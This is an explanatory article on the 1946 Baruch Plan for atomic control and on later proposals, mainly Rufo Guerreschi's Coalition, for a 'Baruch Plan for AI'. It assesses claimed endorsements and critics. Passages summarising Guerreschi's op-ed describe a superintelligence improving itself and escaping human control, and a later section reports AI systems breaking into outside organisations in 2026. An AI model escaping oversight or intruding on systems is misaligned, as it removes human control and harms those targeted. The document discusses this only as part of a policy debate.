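# Calls for a "Baruch Plan for AI" since 2023

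## The 1946 Baruch Plan and its separate parts

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as the American delegate, presented it on 14 June 1946 to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the UN had set up that January. Baruch wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to run all dangerous atomic activities, penalties for any state that broke the agreement, and a rule that no great power could veto those penalties. The Soviet Union refused the terms, and the talks continued until 1949 without producing a treaty. Since 2023, a small coalition and a few writers have used the plan's name to argue for international control of advanced AI.

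### The Commission and the Acheson–Lilienthal Report

On 15 November 1945, before anyone had a plan for international control of atomic energy, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued an Agreed Declaration in favour of it. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) summarised their three reasons: the bomb was more destructive than anything known before, there was no adequate military defence against it, and no single nation could keep a monopoly on it. In December, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed a UN commission at a meeting in Moscow, and the General Assembly created one on 24 January 1946.

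The Commission consisted of the eleven states on the Security Council plus Canada. It reported to the Council, which had to approve its rules. Within the Commission, decisions required only a simple majority and no member had a veto, according to *Atomic Energy Commission* (1947), a digest of its early work. The Assembly asked it for proposals on four matters: the exchange of basic scientific information for peaceful ends, control of atomic energy to ensure its peaceful use, the elimination of atomic and other weapons of mass destruction from national arsenals, and safeguards, by inspection and other means, to protect complying states. The work was to proceed in stages, with success at each stage building confidence for the next.

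The US government meanwhile needed a proposal. Secretary of State James Byrnes had appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee assigned the study to five consultants. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. In about seven weeks, they toured the atomic installations at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which they finished on 16 March.

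Its main idea came from doubts about inspection. In the covering letter, Acheson's committee saw "little hope" in an agency with only police-like powers, watching national programmes whose governments had merely promised not to use atomic energy for war. The committee preferred an agency that would do the dangerous work itself, also have powers of inspection, and leave national and private research as free as possible.

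Much of the letter concerns what the United States would give away, and when. Acheson and his colleagues estimated that the information needed merely to debate the plan could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The Authority would take over physical assets in stages, first raw materials, then industrial production and finally explosives. The plan required the United States to stop making bombs "at some stage", but Acheson and his colleagues left the date to the government.

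Byrnes released the report as a basis for public discussion, "not as a statement of policy". Baruch presented the American offer in a speech three months later.

Baruch made that offer in person, though at least one widely read online account mistakenly has Trygve Lie, the UN Secretary-General, presenting the plan. The State Department published the text, Baruch's *United States atomic energy proposals* (1946), with the words "as presented by Bernard M. Baruch" in the title. On the evening of the presentation, the Australian Delegation to the United Nations cabled home that Baruch's statement had taken up most of the morning's meeting (*Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, 1946).

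### What Baruch proposed

Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech, which is famous for its opening line about "the quick and the dead". The proposals consist of four powers for the Authority, five violations, a passage on the veto and fourteen numbered measures. They fall into six parts.

The central part of the plan was to give an international Authority "managerial control or ownership" of all atomic work that could threaten world security. The form of control varied with the activity. The Authority would have to manage all plants that made fissionable material in dangerous quantities, and own their output. For uranium and thorium deposits, Baruch asked only for "dominion", with arrangements that could differ from one deposit to the next. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to detect cheating. Its plants and stockpiles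 would be spread around the world.

This arrangement makes violations easier to detect. Because only the Authority may run such plants, a plant in anyone else's hands is already a violation. Inspectors don't have to work out what it is for, as they would if governments could run plants for peaceful purposes. Baruch called an unauthorized plant "an unambiguous danger signal".

The Authority would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Nations and their citizens could get licences for research reactors, radioactive tracers and, to some extent, power production. The Authority's representatives would need free entry and exit everywhere, although Baruch expected them to do much of the inspecting in the course of other work, such as surveying for ore. Countries could have national atomic agencies, subordinate to the Authority as far as its work required. Baruch admitted that the line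 between dangerous and safe activities was "not hard and fast" and asked for it to be constantly re-examined.

The Authority also had a duty to promote peaceful uses. It would lease out denatured material, which is fissionable material treated to make it hard to use in a bomb, though Baruch cautioned that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. He thought the Authority's own research would also improve security, because a body that led the world in atomic knowledge would be better at recognising misuse.

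Then came sanctions. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five offences:

- illegal possession or use of an atomic bomb;
- illegal possession or separation of material fit for a bomb;
- seizure of a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
- wilful interference with the Authority's activities;
- dangerous projects without a licence from the Authority, or contrary to one.

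Baruch named no specific penalty. The nations could make the punishments as serious as they wished, as long as these were quick and certain. He also suggested that the UN could hold individuals responsible, on the principles the Allies were then applying at Nuremberg.

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could penalise a state only if all five permanent members (the Soviet Union, Britain, China, France and the United States) agreed, so any one of them could shield itself or a friendly state. Baruch's condition was a veto waiver, under which there would be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He argued that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized one of the Authority's plants on its own soil might need twelve months, or fewer if it had prepared in secret. A long debate in the Council could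 use up most of that warning time.

This waiver was narrow. Baruch said that the veto concerned him "only as it affects this particular problem", and he proposed no change to it for other Council business, from invasions to the admission of new members. The Spectator (1946) quoted this limit in London a week later. Elsewhere in the speech, Baruch raised the idea of guarantees against germ weapons, gas and even war itself, but he proposed no new voting rule for them. He had described the waiver to a Senate committee before the speech, according to a press report of 12 June in *Big Five's Right of Veto*, from the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

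The sixth part was a transition by stages, which the Authority's charter would set out. The United States would release information and yield control step by step. It would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and ensure that the Authority had the full know-how only once the control system was operating effectively, with punishments in place. Neither Baruch nor Acheson gave a date for this. Acheson's committee described a sequence that began with raw materials, so other countries could expect to open their uranium deposits to the Authority while the American arsenal was still intact.

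Four of the six parts come from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report: international management of the dangerous work, lighter supervision of the rest, promotion of peaceful uses, and transfer by stages. The standard account credits Baruch with adding the sanctions and the veto waiver, and the report's layout fits this. Barnard and colleagues gave chapters to safe and dangerous activities, constructive applications, and the Authority's functions and organisation, and a section to the transition. They gave no chapter or section to punishment or voting in the Security Council, and they deliberately left aside the questions that would arise in getting other nations to agree. So a later proposal for an international authority without sanctions or a veto waiver owes more to Acheson and Lilienthal than to Baruch, even if its backers call it a Baruch Plan.

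### The Soviet counter-proposal

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a three-page treaty, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Its signatories would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violators severely, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report in Papers Past. Any country could sign, whether or not it belonged to the UN. A companion proposal covered peaceful uses of atomic energy.

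Baruch wanted an international control system running before the United States, the only country with bombs, destroyed them. Gromyko reversed this sequence by proposing that the United States destroy its bombs within three months, long before any such system could be running.

The Soviet position on enforcement moved a little over the summer. In July Gromyko insisted on sovereignty, meaning that nations would punish violators within their own borders, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*. By the end of the month he said he had been misinterpreted as favouring national action alone. He told a committee of the Commission that the Security Council could step in and impose sanctions if necessary, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. This was a concession on sanctions but not on waiving the veto, which the Soviet Union would keep in the Council. He also thought that the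 Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

The dispute over whether prohibition or control of atomic weapons should come first was still going in June 1948, as the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) records. Dmitry Manuilsky of Soviet Ukraine, which had its own UN seat, compared it to Chicago deciding to stop the slaughter of cattle. The obvious course, he said, would be to forbid slaughter and then enforce the ban, but butchers hoping to dodge the ban would insist on first controlling the ore used to make their knives. The Colombian delegate replied that he could not see how anyone would check the destruction of existing bombs before a control body existed, and that the General Assembly's mandate listed control before elimination.

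Manuilsky's comparison is weak in one respect, because slaughterhouses are hard to hide and a city has police, whereas a bomb programme could be kept secret and in 1948 nobody had the right to go and look for one. His complaint about the order of events still had force, because the American sequence would have left one country armed throughout the transition. It is doubtful that Moscow would have accepted any sequence. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, argues that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable.

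### The votes of 1946 and 1948

The December 1946 vote on the Baruch Plan took place in the Atomic Energy Commission, where the Soviet Union had no veto and did not vote against the plan. Popular accounts often say the Soviet Union "vetoed" the plan without specifying which vote they mean, and some place the refusal in the Security Council that month.

On 30 December 1946, at Lake Success, New York, the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted its first report. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported for the New York Herald Tribune that the report's main body ran to 85 pages and that the political recommendations differed only slightly from a resolution Baruch had introduced on 5 December. The majority wanted an international agency that would itself manage the plants making nuclear fuel, and a treaty that barred any veto on behalf of a wilful violator. The United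 States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

Gromyko had spoken against the veto clause that morning, arguing that it undermined the unanimity of the five great powers and contradicted the Charter. In the same speech he accepted that the control and inspection bodies should make their own decisions by majority where appropriate. The veto dispute was therefore about punishment, not the Authority's daily business. Kihss called the veto over punishments the only major disagreement, but this was too hopeful, since Gromyko also renewed his demand for an early convention banning the weapons.

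The actual veto came almost eighteen months later. On 22 June 1948, at Lake Success, the Security Council voted on S/836, an American draft resolution to approve the Commission's work. The resolution would have endorsed the main findings and proposals of the first two reports as the "necessary basis" for international control, and approved the third report, in which the Commission recommended suspending its own negotiations. Nine members voted in favour: Argentina, Belgium, Canada, China, Colombia, France, Syria, Britain and the United States. The Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against, and the resolution failed because the Soviet Union was a permanent member. General Andrew McNaughton of Canada immediately called it a veto. Washington had expected it. The instructions that the US State Department (1948) sent out on 11 June treated a Soviet vote in favour as an "unlikely event".

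The Soviet Union vetoed the Council's approval of three reports, one of which recommended suspending the Commission's talks. Manuilsky objected first to the suspension. The Council's president, Faris el-Khouri of Syria, concluded that because the vote had failed, the suspension had not taken effect and the Commission was still responsible for the matter.

The Council held a second vote that afternoon. Canada moved, in S/852, simply to send the three reports to the General Assembly "as a matter of special concern". Gromyko denied that the motion was procedural, which mattered because the veto applies only to matters of substance, but he chose not to press the point. The motion passed by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining.

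On 4 November 1948 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, approved by 40 votes to 6 the findings and proposals that the Security Council had been unable to endorse. In resolution 191 (III), *Reports of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1948), it also expressed "deep concern" at the impasse. It asked the Commission's six permanent members (the five great powers and Canada) to find out whether any basis for agreement existed, and called on the Commission to resume work in the meantime.

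The Commission resumed work only briefly. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, its Working Committee resolved in 1949, by 8 votes to 2 with Egypt abstaining, that further study would not be useful until the six powers had found a basis for agreement. On 23 September Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion, and a month later the six reported fundamental differences. The plan's principles had by then won large majorities in the Commission and the Assembly, but no UN body ever had a finished treaty to vote on.

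### A checklist for later proposals

Each entry below gives the test that a later proposal has to meet to count as having that part of the 1946 plan.

1. International ownership or management of dangerous activities. An international body runs the most dangerous work itself or owns what it produces. Supervision of national or private programmes falls short of this. (Acheson–Lilienthal, kept by Baruch.)
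2. Licensing and inspection of the rest. Governments, companies and researchers carry on the less dangerous work, but they need the body's permission and must let its inspectors in. (Acheson–Lilienthal in outline, with the licensing terms in Baruch's speech.)
3. Promotion of peaceful uses. The same body has a positive duty to develop and spread the benefits. (Acheson–Lilienthal, kept by Baruch.)
4. Sanctions for listed violations. The agreement names the offences in advance and attaches penalties to them. A general call for enforcement is too vague to qualify. (Baruch.)
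5. The veto waiver. No permanent member of the Security Council can block punishment for those offences. Majority voting inside the new body is a different and much easier thing, which Gromyko himself accepted, while abolishing the veto altogether goes well beyond anything Baruch asked for. (Baruch.)
6. Transition by stages. Control arrives step by step, and the leading power gives up its own weapons, or its own lead, only once the system works. (Acheson–Lilienthal left the date open; Baruch made it conditional on working controls and punishments.)

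## Who has called for a Baruch Plan for AI, and how strongly

Very few people have explicitly called for a Baruch Plan for AI. The clearest calls come from one man, Rufo Guerreschi, an activist who convened the Coalition in July 2024. A larger number of people have brought up the 1946 plan while talking about AI, some with approval and some as a warning that such schemes fail. Campaigners tend to add all of these people together. To sort them, it helps to define three things that a speaker can do with the plan's name:

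- Drawing an analogy means comparing AI, or the response to it, with the plan or its history. The comparison commits the speaker to nothing, and may even serve to show that international control doesn't work.
- Approving of the plan as an option means treating an AI version as worth study or negotiation, while leaving open whether it is the right choice.
- Calling for an AI version means urging governments or others to create one, with the 1946 plan as the declared model.

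One way to tell these groups apart is by what a speaker could do next without contradiction. Someone who only drew the analogy could oppose an international AI authority the next day, and someone who approved of the option could look into it and decide against it. Someone who called for it would have to admit to a change of mind before opposing it. Many people who want international regulation of AI never mention the 1946 plan, and they don't belong in any of these groups.

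### The Coalition's five names

The Coalition's main evidence of wider support is a list of five people. Guerreschi published it on the Effective Altruism Forum in a fundraising appeal written before a trip to Washington planned for February 2026. He wrote that none of the five belongs to the Coalition and that they had "independently called for or endorsed the Baruch Plan model for AI governance". The table compares his wording for each person with what that wording can support.

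| Person | Date and occasion | Guerreschi's wording | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic | May 2023, The Economist | "suggested the Baruch Plan for AI governance" | An analogy, going by The Economist's own sentence |
| Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute | December 2023, podcast | "suggested it" | Approval or a call, if the verb is accurate |
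| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist and Turing Award winner | July 2024, podcast | "an important avenue to explore" (quoting Bengio) | Approval as an option |
| Ian Hogarth, UK AI Safety Institute | None given | "referenced the Baruch Plan as a model" | An analogy, perhaps approval |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | None given | "referenced the model" | A mention |

Clark's is the only entry for which Guerreschi names a published article, and the article reports a comparison, not the proposal that Guerreschi's word "suggested" implies. In The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023), a columnist described visiting Anthropic's San Francisco offices, where Clark "drew an analogy" between the Baruch Plan and the need for global co-ordination to prevent the proliferation of harmful AI. The columnist was struck that an entrepreneur would compare his own product, "even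 tangentially", to a nuclear bomb. The analogy does suggest that Clark wanted international co-ordination, but many people want that while opposing a UN monopoly on AI.

He uses the same verb for Tallinn but doesn't quote him. The verb overstated what The Economist wrote about Clark, so it is weak evidence by itself. Tallinn may have called for a Baruch Plan in December 2023, or he may have said something close to what Clark said.

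Bengio's entry is the best of the five because it quotes him. According to Guerreschi, Bengio described the plan as "an important avenue to explore to avoid a globally catastrophic outcome". That is fairly warm approval from a scientist of his standing, but it only recommends exploring the option. The quotation also doesn't name the plan, so the reader depends on Guerreschi for what the "avenue" was. Bengio could have meant the whole 1946 design, with its international monopoly and veto waiver, or the general idea of an enforced treaty.

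Guerreschi claims only that Hogarth and Bostrom "referenced" the plan, which does not amount to calling for one. He gives no date or quotation for either.

Below the list, Guerreschi observes that these people "converge on the same historical analogy", which is a fair summary of most of the entries. He then offers to "translate that consensus into action", which doesn't follow, because people who share an analogy don't necessarily share a policy. Several writers have told the story of 1946 to argue against doing anything like it again. If the list's dates are right, it does show that prominent people in AI were discussing the plan a year before Guerreschi had a coalition named after it.

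### Guerreschi's op-ed of June 2024

The clearest explicit call came a few weeks before the Coalition formed. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, launched Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only goal was to build safe superintelligence. Guerreschi, who then ran the Trustless Computing Association, responded within about a week. In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, published on his own website, he wrote that "we Urgently Need a 'Baruch Plan for AI'". The website Other News ran a slightly different version under the stronger title "Only a 'Baruch Plan for AI' Can Save Us".

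His argument begins with the risk of losing control of superintelligence, which he defines as AI that far surpasses the most gifted human minds. Such a system could do the work of the best AI researchers, so it would most likely begin to improve itself, and the resulting chain of inventions would escape human control. He rates the chance of keeping control as "exceedingly low". He allows that an uncontrolled superintelligence might have a lasting interest in protecting humanity, but says it might also kill most people because they were in its way.

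He also worries about what happens if people succeed in controlling it. He expects control to end up with the leaders or security services of whichever state had power over the company that built it, which he thinks would concentrate power undemocratically for a very long time. A safer technical design, which Sutskever was offering, would therefore address at most half of his worries.

He then argues that no one will stop voluntarily. He sees the race as one between two blocs of states, led by the United States and China, with companies secondary. He asks readers to imagine running a national security agency in either country, with a budget of tens of billions and a rival who might pull ahead. "Wouldn't you also charge ahead", he asks, even at the risk of a runaway superintelligence? If so, restraint by one laboratory or one country achieves little, and only an agreement binding all the major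 powers can help.

Guerreschi cites the Baruch Plan as proof that a leading power once offered such an agreement. He contrasts Sutskever with Oppenheimer, who, by his account, resisted work on the hydrogen bomb and worked for international control instead. In the version on his website, he suggests that Sutskever, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, should work with political scientists on a sort of "Acheson-Lilienthal Report for AI".

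He wants a different kind of negotiation to create an International AI Development Authority. He blames the failure of 1946 on the need to satisfy every veto-holder from the start, and argues that a constituent assembly would avoid this, citing the making of the US Constitution. As few as seven states from different parts of the world would agree on the assembly's mandate and election rules, then invite the others. Richer, more populous and more powerful states would have more votes until the gap in literacy and internet access had closed. The United States and China could join only if both did. The veto-holding powers would give their approval at the end of the process.

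Members would also share a public-private laboratory. The whole enterprise would cost at least 15 billion dollars in the long run. He hopes that early members such as Taiwan, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel, which are important to the AI supply chain, would give the group some leverage over the superpowers.

The part about the race is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on runaway self-improvement, and a reader who only fears that one government will gain too much power can accept it. The claim about self-improvement is weaker. Guerreschi derives most of it from the definition of superintelligence as something that outperforms the best researchers. But how fast its research would go, and whether people could interrupt it, depends on experiments, chips and electricity, which the definition doesn't cover.

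The laboratory is a larger problem. It would mainly develop AI that humans can control, but Guerreschi also gives it a sizeable programme on "safe and beneficial superintelligence", in case it needs to build one before its competitors do. This is close to what he regrets Sutskever doing. Baruch's Authority would have had no lawful rivals, but Guerreschi's laboratory would start work before the American and Chinese programmes joined the agreement, and would compete with them until both did.

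Guerreschi's account of the original plan is also unreliable. He writes that Russia answered with "a similar proposal", although Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed first and offered no international authority to run the dangerous plants. He says the plan failed to get past each of the five veto-holders, when four of them supported it in every vote. He also says national programmes, public or private, would have built the facilities under the Authority's licence, but Baruch allowed that only for the less dangerous work. He concludes that the plan would have amounted to "a federal and democratic world government", which goes far beyond the narrow veto waiver Baruch requested. The op-ed therefore makes the plan seem bolder on world government and milder on ownership than it was.

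### Retelling 1946 without reviving it

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, and the political scientist Graham Allison use the same history to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They recall how Henry Stimson, Truman's secretary of war, proposed sharing the atomic monopoly with Stalin and Churchill, and they trace the idea through Acheson's committee to Gromyko's rejection of it at the UN. They never use the phrase "Baruch Plan", instead calling the proposal Acheson's plan, with Baruch as the negotiator. They also leave out the sanctions and the veto waiver.

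They then considered three demands about AI. Elon Musk wanted a six-month pause in development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted the technology abolished, and the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted a global governmental body to control it. They argued that all three "essentially repeat proposals from the nuclear era that failed", because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They said that no great power had ever given up developing a new technology when it feared a competitor's use of it, and that even Britain and France built their own bombs despite American protection.

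The grouping is too crude. A global body like the one Marcus wanted resembles the Atomic Development Authority, but a six-month pause doesn't, since governments would regain their freedom of action when it ended. The historical claim is harder to answer. The arms-control successes that Kissinger and Allison list, such as the 1972 limits on missile defences and the 1987 removal of intermediate-range missiles, all came after both superpowers had large arsenals. The 1946 plan would have required the Soviet Union to forgo the bomb before it had one, and a Baruch Plan for AI might require something similar of any country that is behind.

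They also gave three reasons why nuclear lessons transfer badly:

- Private companies, not governments, lead AI development.
- AI is digital, so a rival can't count it the way it counts missiles, and its deployment is hard to observe.
- It is advancing too fast for the lengthy negotiations that produced arms control.

The point about counting is weaker than it looks. Earlier in the article, they say that only the United States and China have the computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models, and that capacity consists of machines in buildings, which can be counted. The point about speed also weakens their own proposal. They wanted a private conversation between President Biden and President Xi in November 2023, an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, national safeguards, and eventually an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA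 was not founded until 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. If AI leaves no time for slow negotiation, a gradual approach may come as late as an ambitious one.

An IAEA-like agency also falls short of the 1946 plan because it would monitor national programmes, an arrangement Acheson's committee had considered inadequate. Kissinger and Allison therefore drew an analogy but rejected the approach that Guerreschi would call for about eight months later.

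A blogger using the name Signore Galilei made a gentler case in June 2026. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* begins with a scene in which scientists warn the US government of an existential threat, the president proposes international control at the UN, and a fearful rival refuses. Readers are meant to think of AI, then learn that the year is 1946. The blogger sympathetically explains that the Soviets refused because they would have had to give up their veto in atomic matters and their chance to build a bomb, and accept intrusive inspections, in return for a "pinky promise" that the Americans would disarm later.

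The essay ends with lessons, though the blogger is unsure which matter most. One is that international agreements are hard, especially with dictatorships, and can fail even when good people negotiate in good faith. The blogger suspects that an agency with limited enforcement powers would be much easier to achieve than one body in control of a whole technology. The blogger also believes that a few small changes to history could have spared the world a great deal of risk, so the essay reads as regret that the plan failed, but it does not propose trying it again for AI. Signore Galilei's view of monopoly is closer to Kissinger's than to Guerreschi's.

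### The atomic comparisons of autumn 2026

Writers compared AI to the atomic bomb more often in September 2026, after AI companies reported that their systems had broken into outside organisations and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development. Few of these writers mentioned Baruch.

Many comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are about the power of the technology or the conscience of its inventors. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an essay in that magazine, gives some examples. Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff and has likened himself to Leo Szilard, a physicist on the Manhattan Project. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often points to the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI. He therefore supports an international body, but his example is the one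 created after the Baruch Plan had failed.

The essay argues that nuclear control can inspire AI policy but not serve as a template for it. Nuclear material is far easier for inspectors to track than the components of AI, and AI is spreading into almost every part of the economy. There is also a political obstacle, because AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which turned fear into action before Truman sent Baruch to the UN. The incidents of 2026 had so far caused no large-scale harm and, according to the essay, seemed unlikely to sustain the public pressure that lasting oversight would need.

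Some writers looked back at the years around 1946 without mentioning the Baruch Plan. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* surveys the American magazine's archive. In August 1945 its editor, Freda Kirchwey, wanted a powerful international body to take charge of the bomb. The physicist J. D. Bernal thought all of humanity should control it, not just a group of governments. By October an editorial had concluded that world government was unfeasible for the time being, because fear of a rival moved people more than the distant fear of destruction. The survey ends in November 1945, seven months before Baruch presented his plan, and does not mention it.

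The omission affects The Nation's conclusion that Cold War politics ended these hopes "within months". In fact the US government adopted much of what Kirchwey had asked for, and the UN argued about it for three years. Those negotiations are a more useful precedent for international control of AI than the editorials, because they show which terms the powers could and couldn't accept.

The Nation also published *Freeze AI!*, an adaptation from the book *Obsolete* that recommends a rival model, the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, proposed in a four-page manifesto that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought such a simple demand would attract the public. A local campaign put the idea on the ballot in three districts of Massachusetts, where 59 per cent of voters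 approved it. Just over two years after the manifesto, about a million people rallied for a freeze in New York.

A freeze requires no international owner or licensing body, and no agreement on how the Security Council votes. Campaigners can explain it in a sentence, which they can't do with the Baruch Plan. Baruch also presented a government's offer, while the freeze movement tried to pressure governments from outside.

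*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, published by Common Dreams in late 2026, argues from the history of the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a moral responsibility. Its long opening compares the heads of AI companies with Herman Kahn, the strategist who calculated how many Americans could die in a survivable nuclear war, and doesn't mention Baruch. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published on 29 September in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) argued that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy.

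Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*, from autumn 2026, cites the Baruch Plan by name to argue against international control. It says the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in America's technological lead, "much as China has done recently with calls for an AI slowdown". The article says co-operation on non-proliferation became possible only years later, after incidents and near-misses. It calls international co-operation "a highly unlikely solution" to current safety concerns, even if President Trump wanted a slowdown, which he did not.

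The comparison with China is somewhat persuasive, because a country that is behind has good reason to distrust a freeze that the leader proposes. The article also argues that because nuclear accidents happened despite state control, neither regulation nor co-operation would do much for AI safety. That doesn't follow, because a list of the accidents that happened doesn't show how many there would have been without state control.

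## The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

When Guerreschi called for a Baruch Plan for AI in June 2024, he was already running a campaign for one. He ran it through the Trustless Computing Association, a small non-profit in Geneva that he had founded about a decade earlier to promote secure digital communications. The Association had spent years asking governments to create an international body to certify highly secure computer systems. In March 2023 it turned to AI and announced the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative in a LinkedIn post that cited the Baruch Plan as an inspiration. The Coalition grew out of that Initiative. Almost all the available information about the history of both comes from Guerreschi and his organisations.

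### From the Initiative to the Coalition

The Initiative planned to start with smaller countries. In *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, a fact sheet from autumn 2024, the Trustless Computing Association hoped to sign up three to seven "highly diverse" states by December 2024 and at least fifteen to thirty by November 2025. These states would start the constituent assembly that Guerreschi described in his op-ed. The Association reported meetings with several interested governments, mainly African and European, and "highly preliminary" talks with three of the five top AI laboratories. It named none of them, and the Coalition's later descriptions of its membership include no states.

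The campaign gathered supporters with the Trustless Computing Association's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024), which it published on 23 April and closed on 1 July. The call is modelled on the Annapolis Convention of 1786, where a few American states began the process that led to the US Constitution. It mentions nuclear history only in passing and never mentions the Baruch Plan. The published list names forty individual signatories, including Elisabetta Trenta, a former Italian defence minister, Kay Firth-Butterfield, a former head of AI at the World Economic Forum, and Guerreschi himself. The Association later counted seven NGOs and more than 45 individuals.

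On 12 June 2024 the Initiative held a "Pre-Summit" alongside the G7 meeting in Italy. In his opening speech, *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (2024), Guerreschi argued for a new Baruch Plan and a constituent assembly, as he did again in an op-ed later that month. The 1946 plan had become the centrepiece of the campaign, and the following month Guerreschi named a new group after it. *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* presented the group as the "primary vehicle" for the Initiative's existing aims and methods, and the Association merged the April coalition into it.

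The fact sheet justifies the name with an earlier version of Guerreschi's 2026 list of prominent supporters. It dates Nick Bostrom's mention of the plan to his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and says Ian Hogarth "called for" a Baruch Plan in 2018. By 2026, Guerreschi claimed only that Hogarth had "referenced" the plan.

### Four dates for one launch

The Coalition's pages give four different dates for its beginning:

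- 1 July 2024, in the Trustless Computing Association's *Partners*;
- 10 September 2024, when six founding organisations announced it, according to the fact sheet;
- 18 December 2024, in a post to the LessWrong forum by Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*;
- 18 December 2025, according to Guerreschi, in *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, a page on the charity-funding site Manifund.

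The last date should be 2024, because the same page refers to "President-Elect Trump" and must predate his inauguration in January 2025. The other three can all be right. Guerreschi brought the group together under its new name in July, the founding members announced it jointly in September, and a public launch followed in December, around the time of a new open call and a 90-page statement of the case. The dates are confusing because he uses the word "launch" for both July and December. July 2024 is the most sensible founding date, since the name, the convenor and the first partners were in place by then, and Guerreschi uses it again in his 2026 material.

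### Members and advisers

The Association's partners page describes the first five members:

- The World Federalist Movement, founded in 1947, led the coalition of NGOs that campaigned for the International Criminal Court. Robert Whitfield chairs its working group on AI.
- PauseAI campaigns internationally for a halt to the most dangerous AI development. Joep Meindertsma led it at the time.
- AItreaty.org is Tolga Bilge's open letter for an AI treaty, which hundreds of people signed. It was not yet an NGO.
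- The International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence was active between 2018 and 2021 and has been dormant since. Its co-leader, Wendell Wallach, also sat on the Association's board.
- The European Center for Peace and Development is an educational institution associated with the UN's University for Peace.

The fact sheet calls these "5 leading NGOs", but by the Association's own description, two of the five had yet to establish themselves as NGOs, and one of those two had stopped operating. The sixth founding organisation was the Association itself.

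Guerreschi reported ten member organisations in the winter of 2024–25, and the number was still ten in 2026. In his 2026 appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, he names only the original five, and lists the World Federalist Movement's Transnational Working Group on AI in place of the Movement itself. A working group can join a campaign without committing its parent organisation, so the later wording is safer to rely on.

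PauseAI confirmed its membership in *CBPAI*, a post on the chat service Discord that asked for volunteers to help set up the new organisation, most of whose website and social media accounts did not yet exist. For the other nine members, the source is the Coalition's own list. Leaders of several member groups also volunteered. Guerreschi's record of volunteer work in the winter of 2024–25 lists 130 hours for Meindertsma, 80 for Wallach, and 60 each for Whitfield and Bilge. The individual entries add up to about 1,800 hours, of which Guerreschi worked 750, or about two-fifths.

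Under the April 2024 call from the Coalition's predecessor, the Initiative, members agreed with the text and pledged to promote the campaign "within their possibilities and abilities". They took on no legal obligation and could leave at any time. Neither the Initiative nor its coalition had legal status. The Coalition has since become a registered Italian non-profit, but its descriptions of its members mention no duties beyond contributing time and advice.

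The Coalition claims more than forty advisers, all of them individuals. In his 2026 appeal, Guerreschi describes seven of them by their positions, including a former chief cryptologist of the US National Security Agency (NSA), a former chief economist of the World Economic Forum, an emeritus professor of international law at Princeton and the chair of a UN commission on science and technology. He also refers to advisers "from the NSA, World Economic Forum, UN, Princeton", which could suggest that these institutions are involved. Several of the people he describes have left the posts he mentions, and the advisers' employers have no part in the campaign.

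### The turn to Trump

In January 2025 Guerreschi still opposed leaving the treaty to the two superpowers. He told LessWrong readers that "We can't rely either on China and the US defining such a treaty". He argued that outsiders could not judge progress until the text was public, and that other countries would refuse strict bans they had not helped to write. On his Manifund page from about the same time, he proposed both to persuade heads of state, "especially of China and the US", and to assemble a critical mass of smaller countries.

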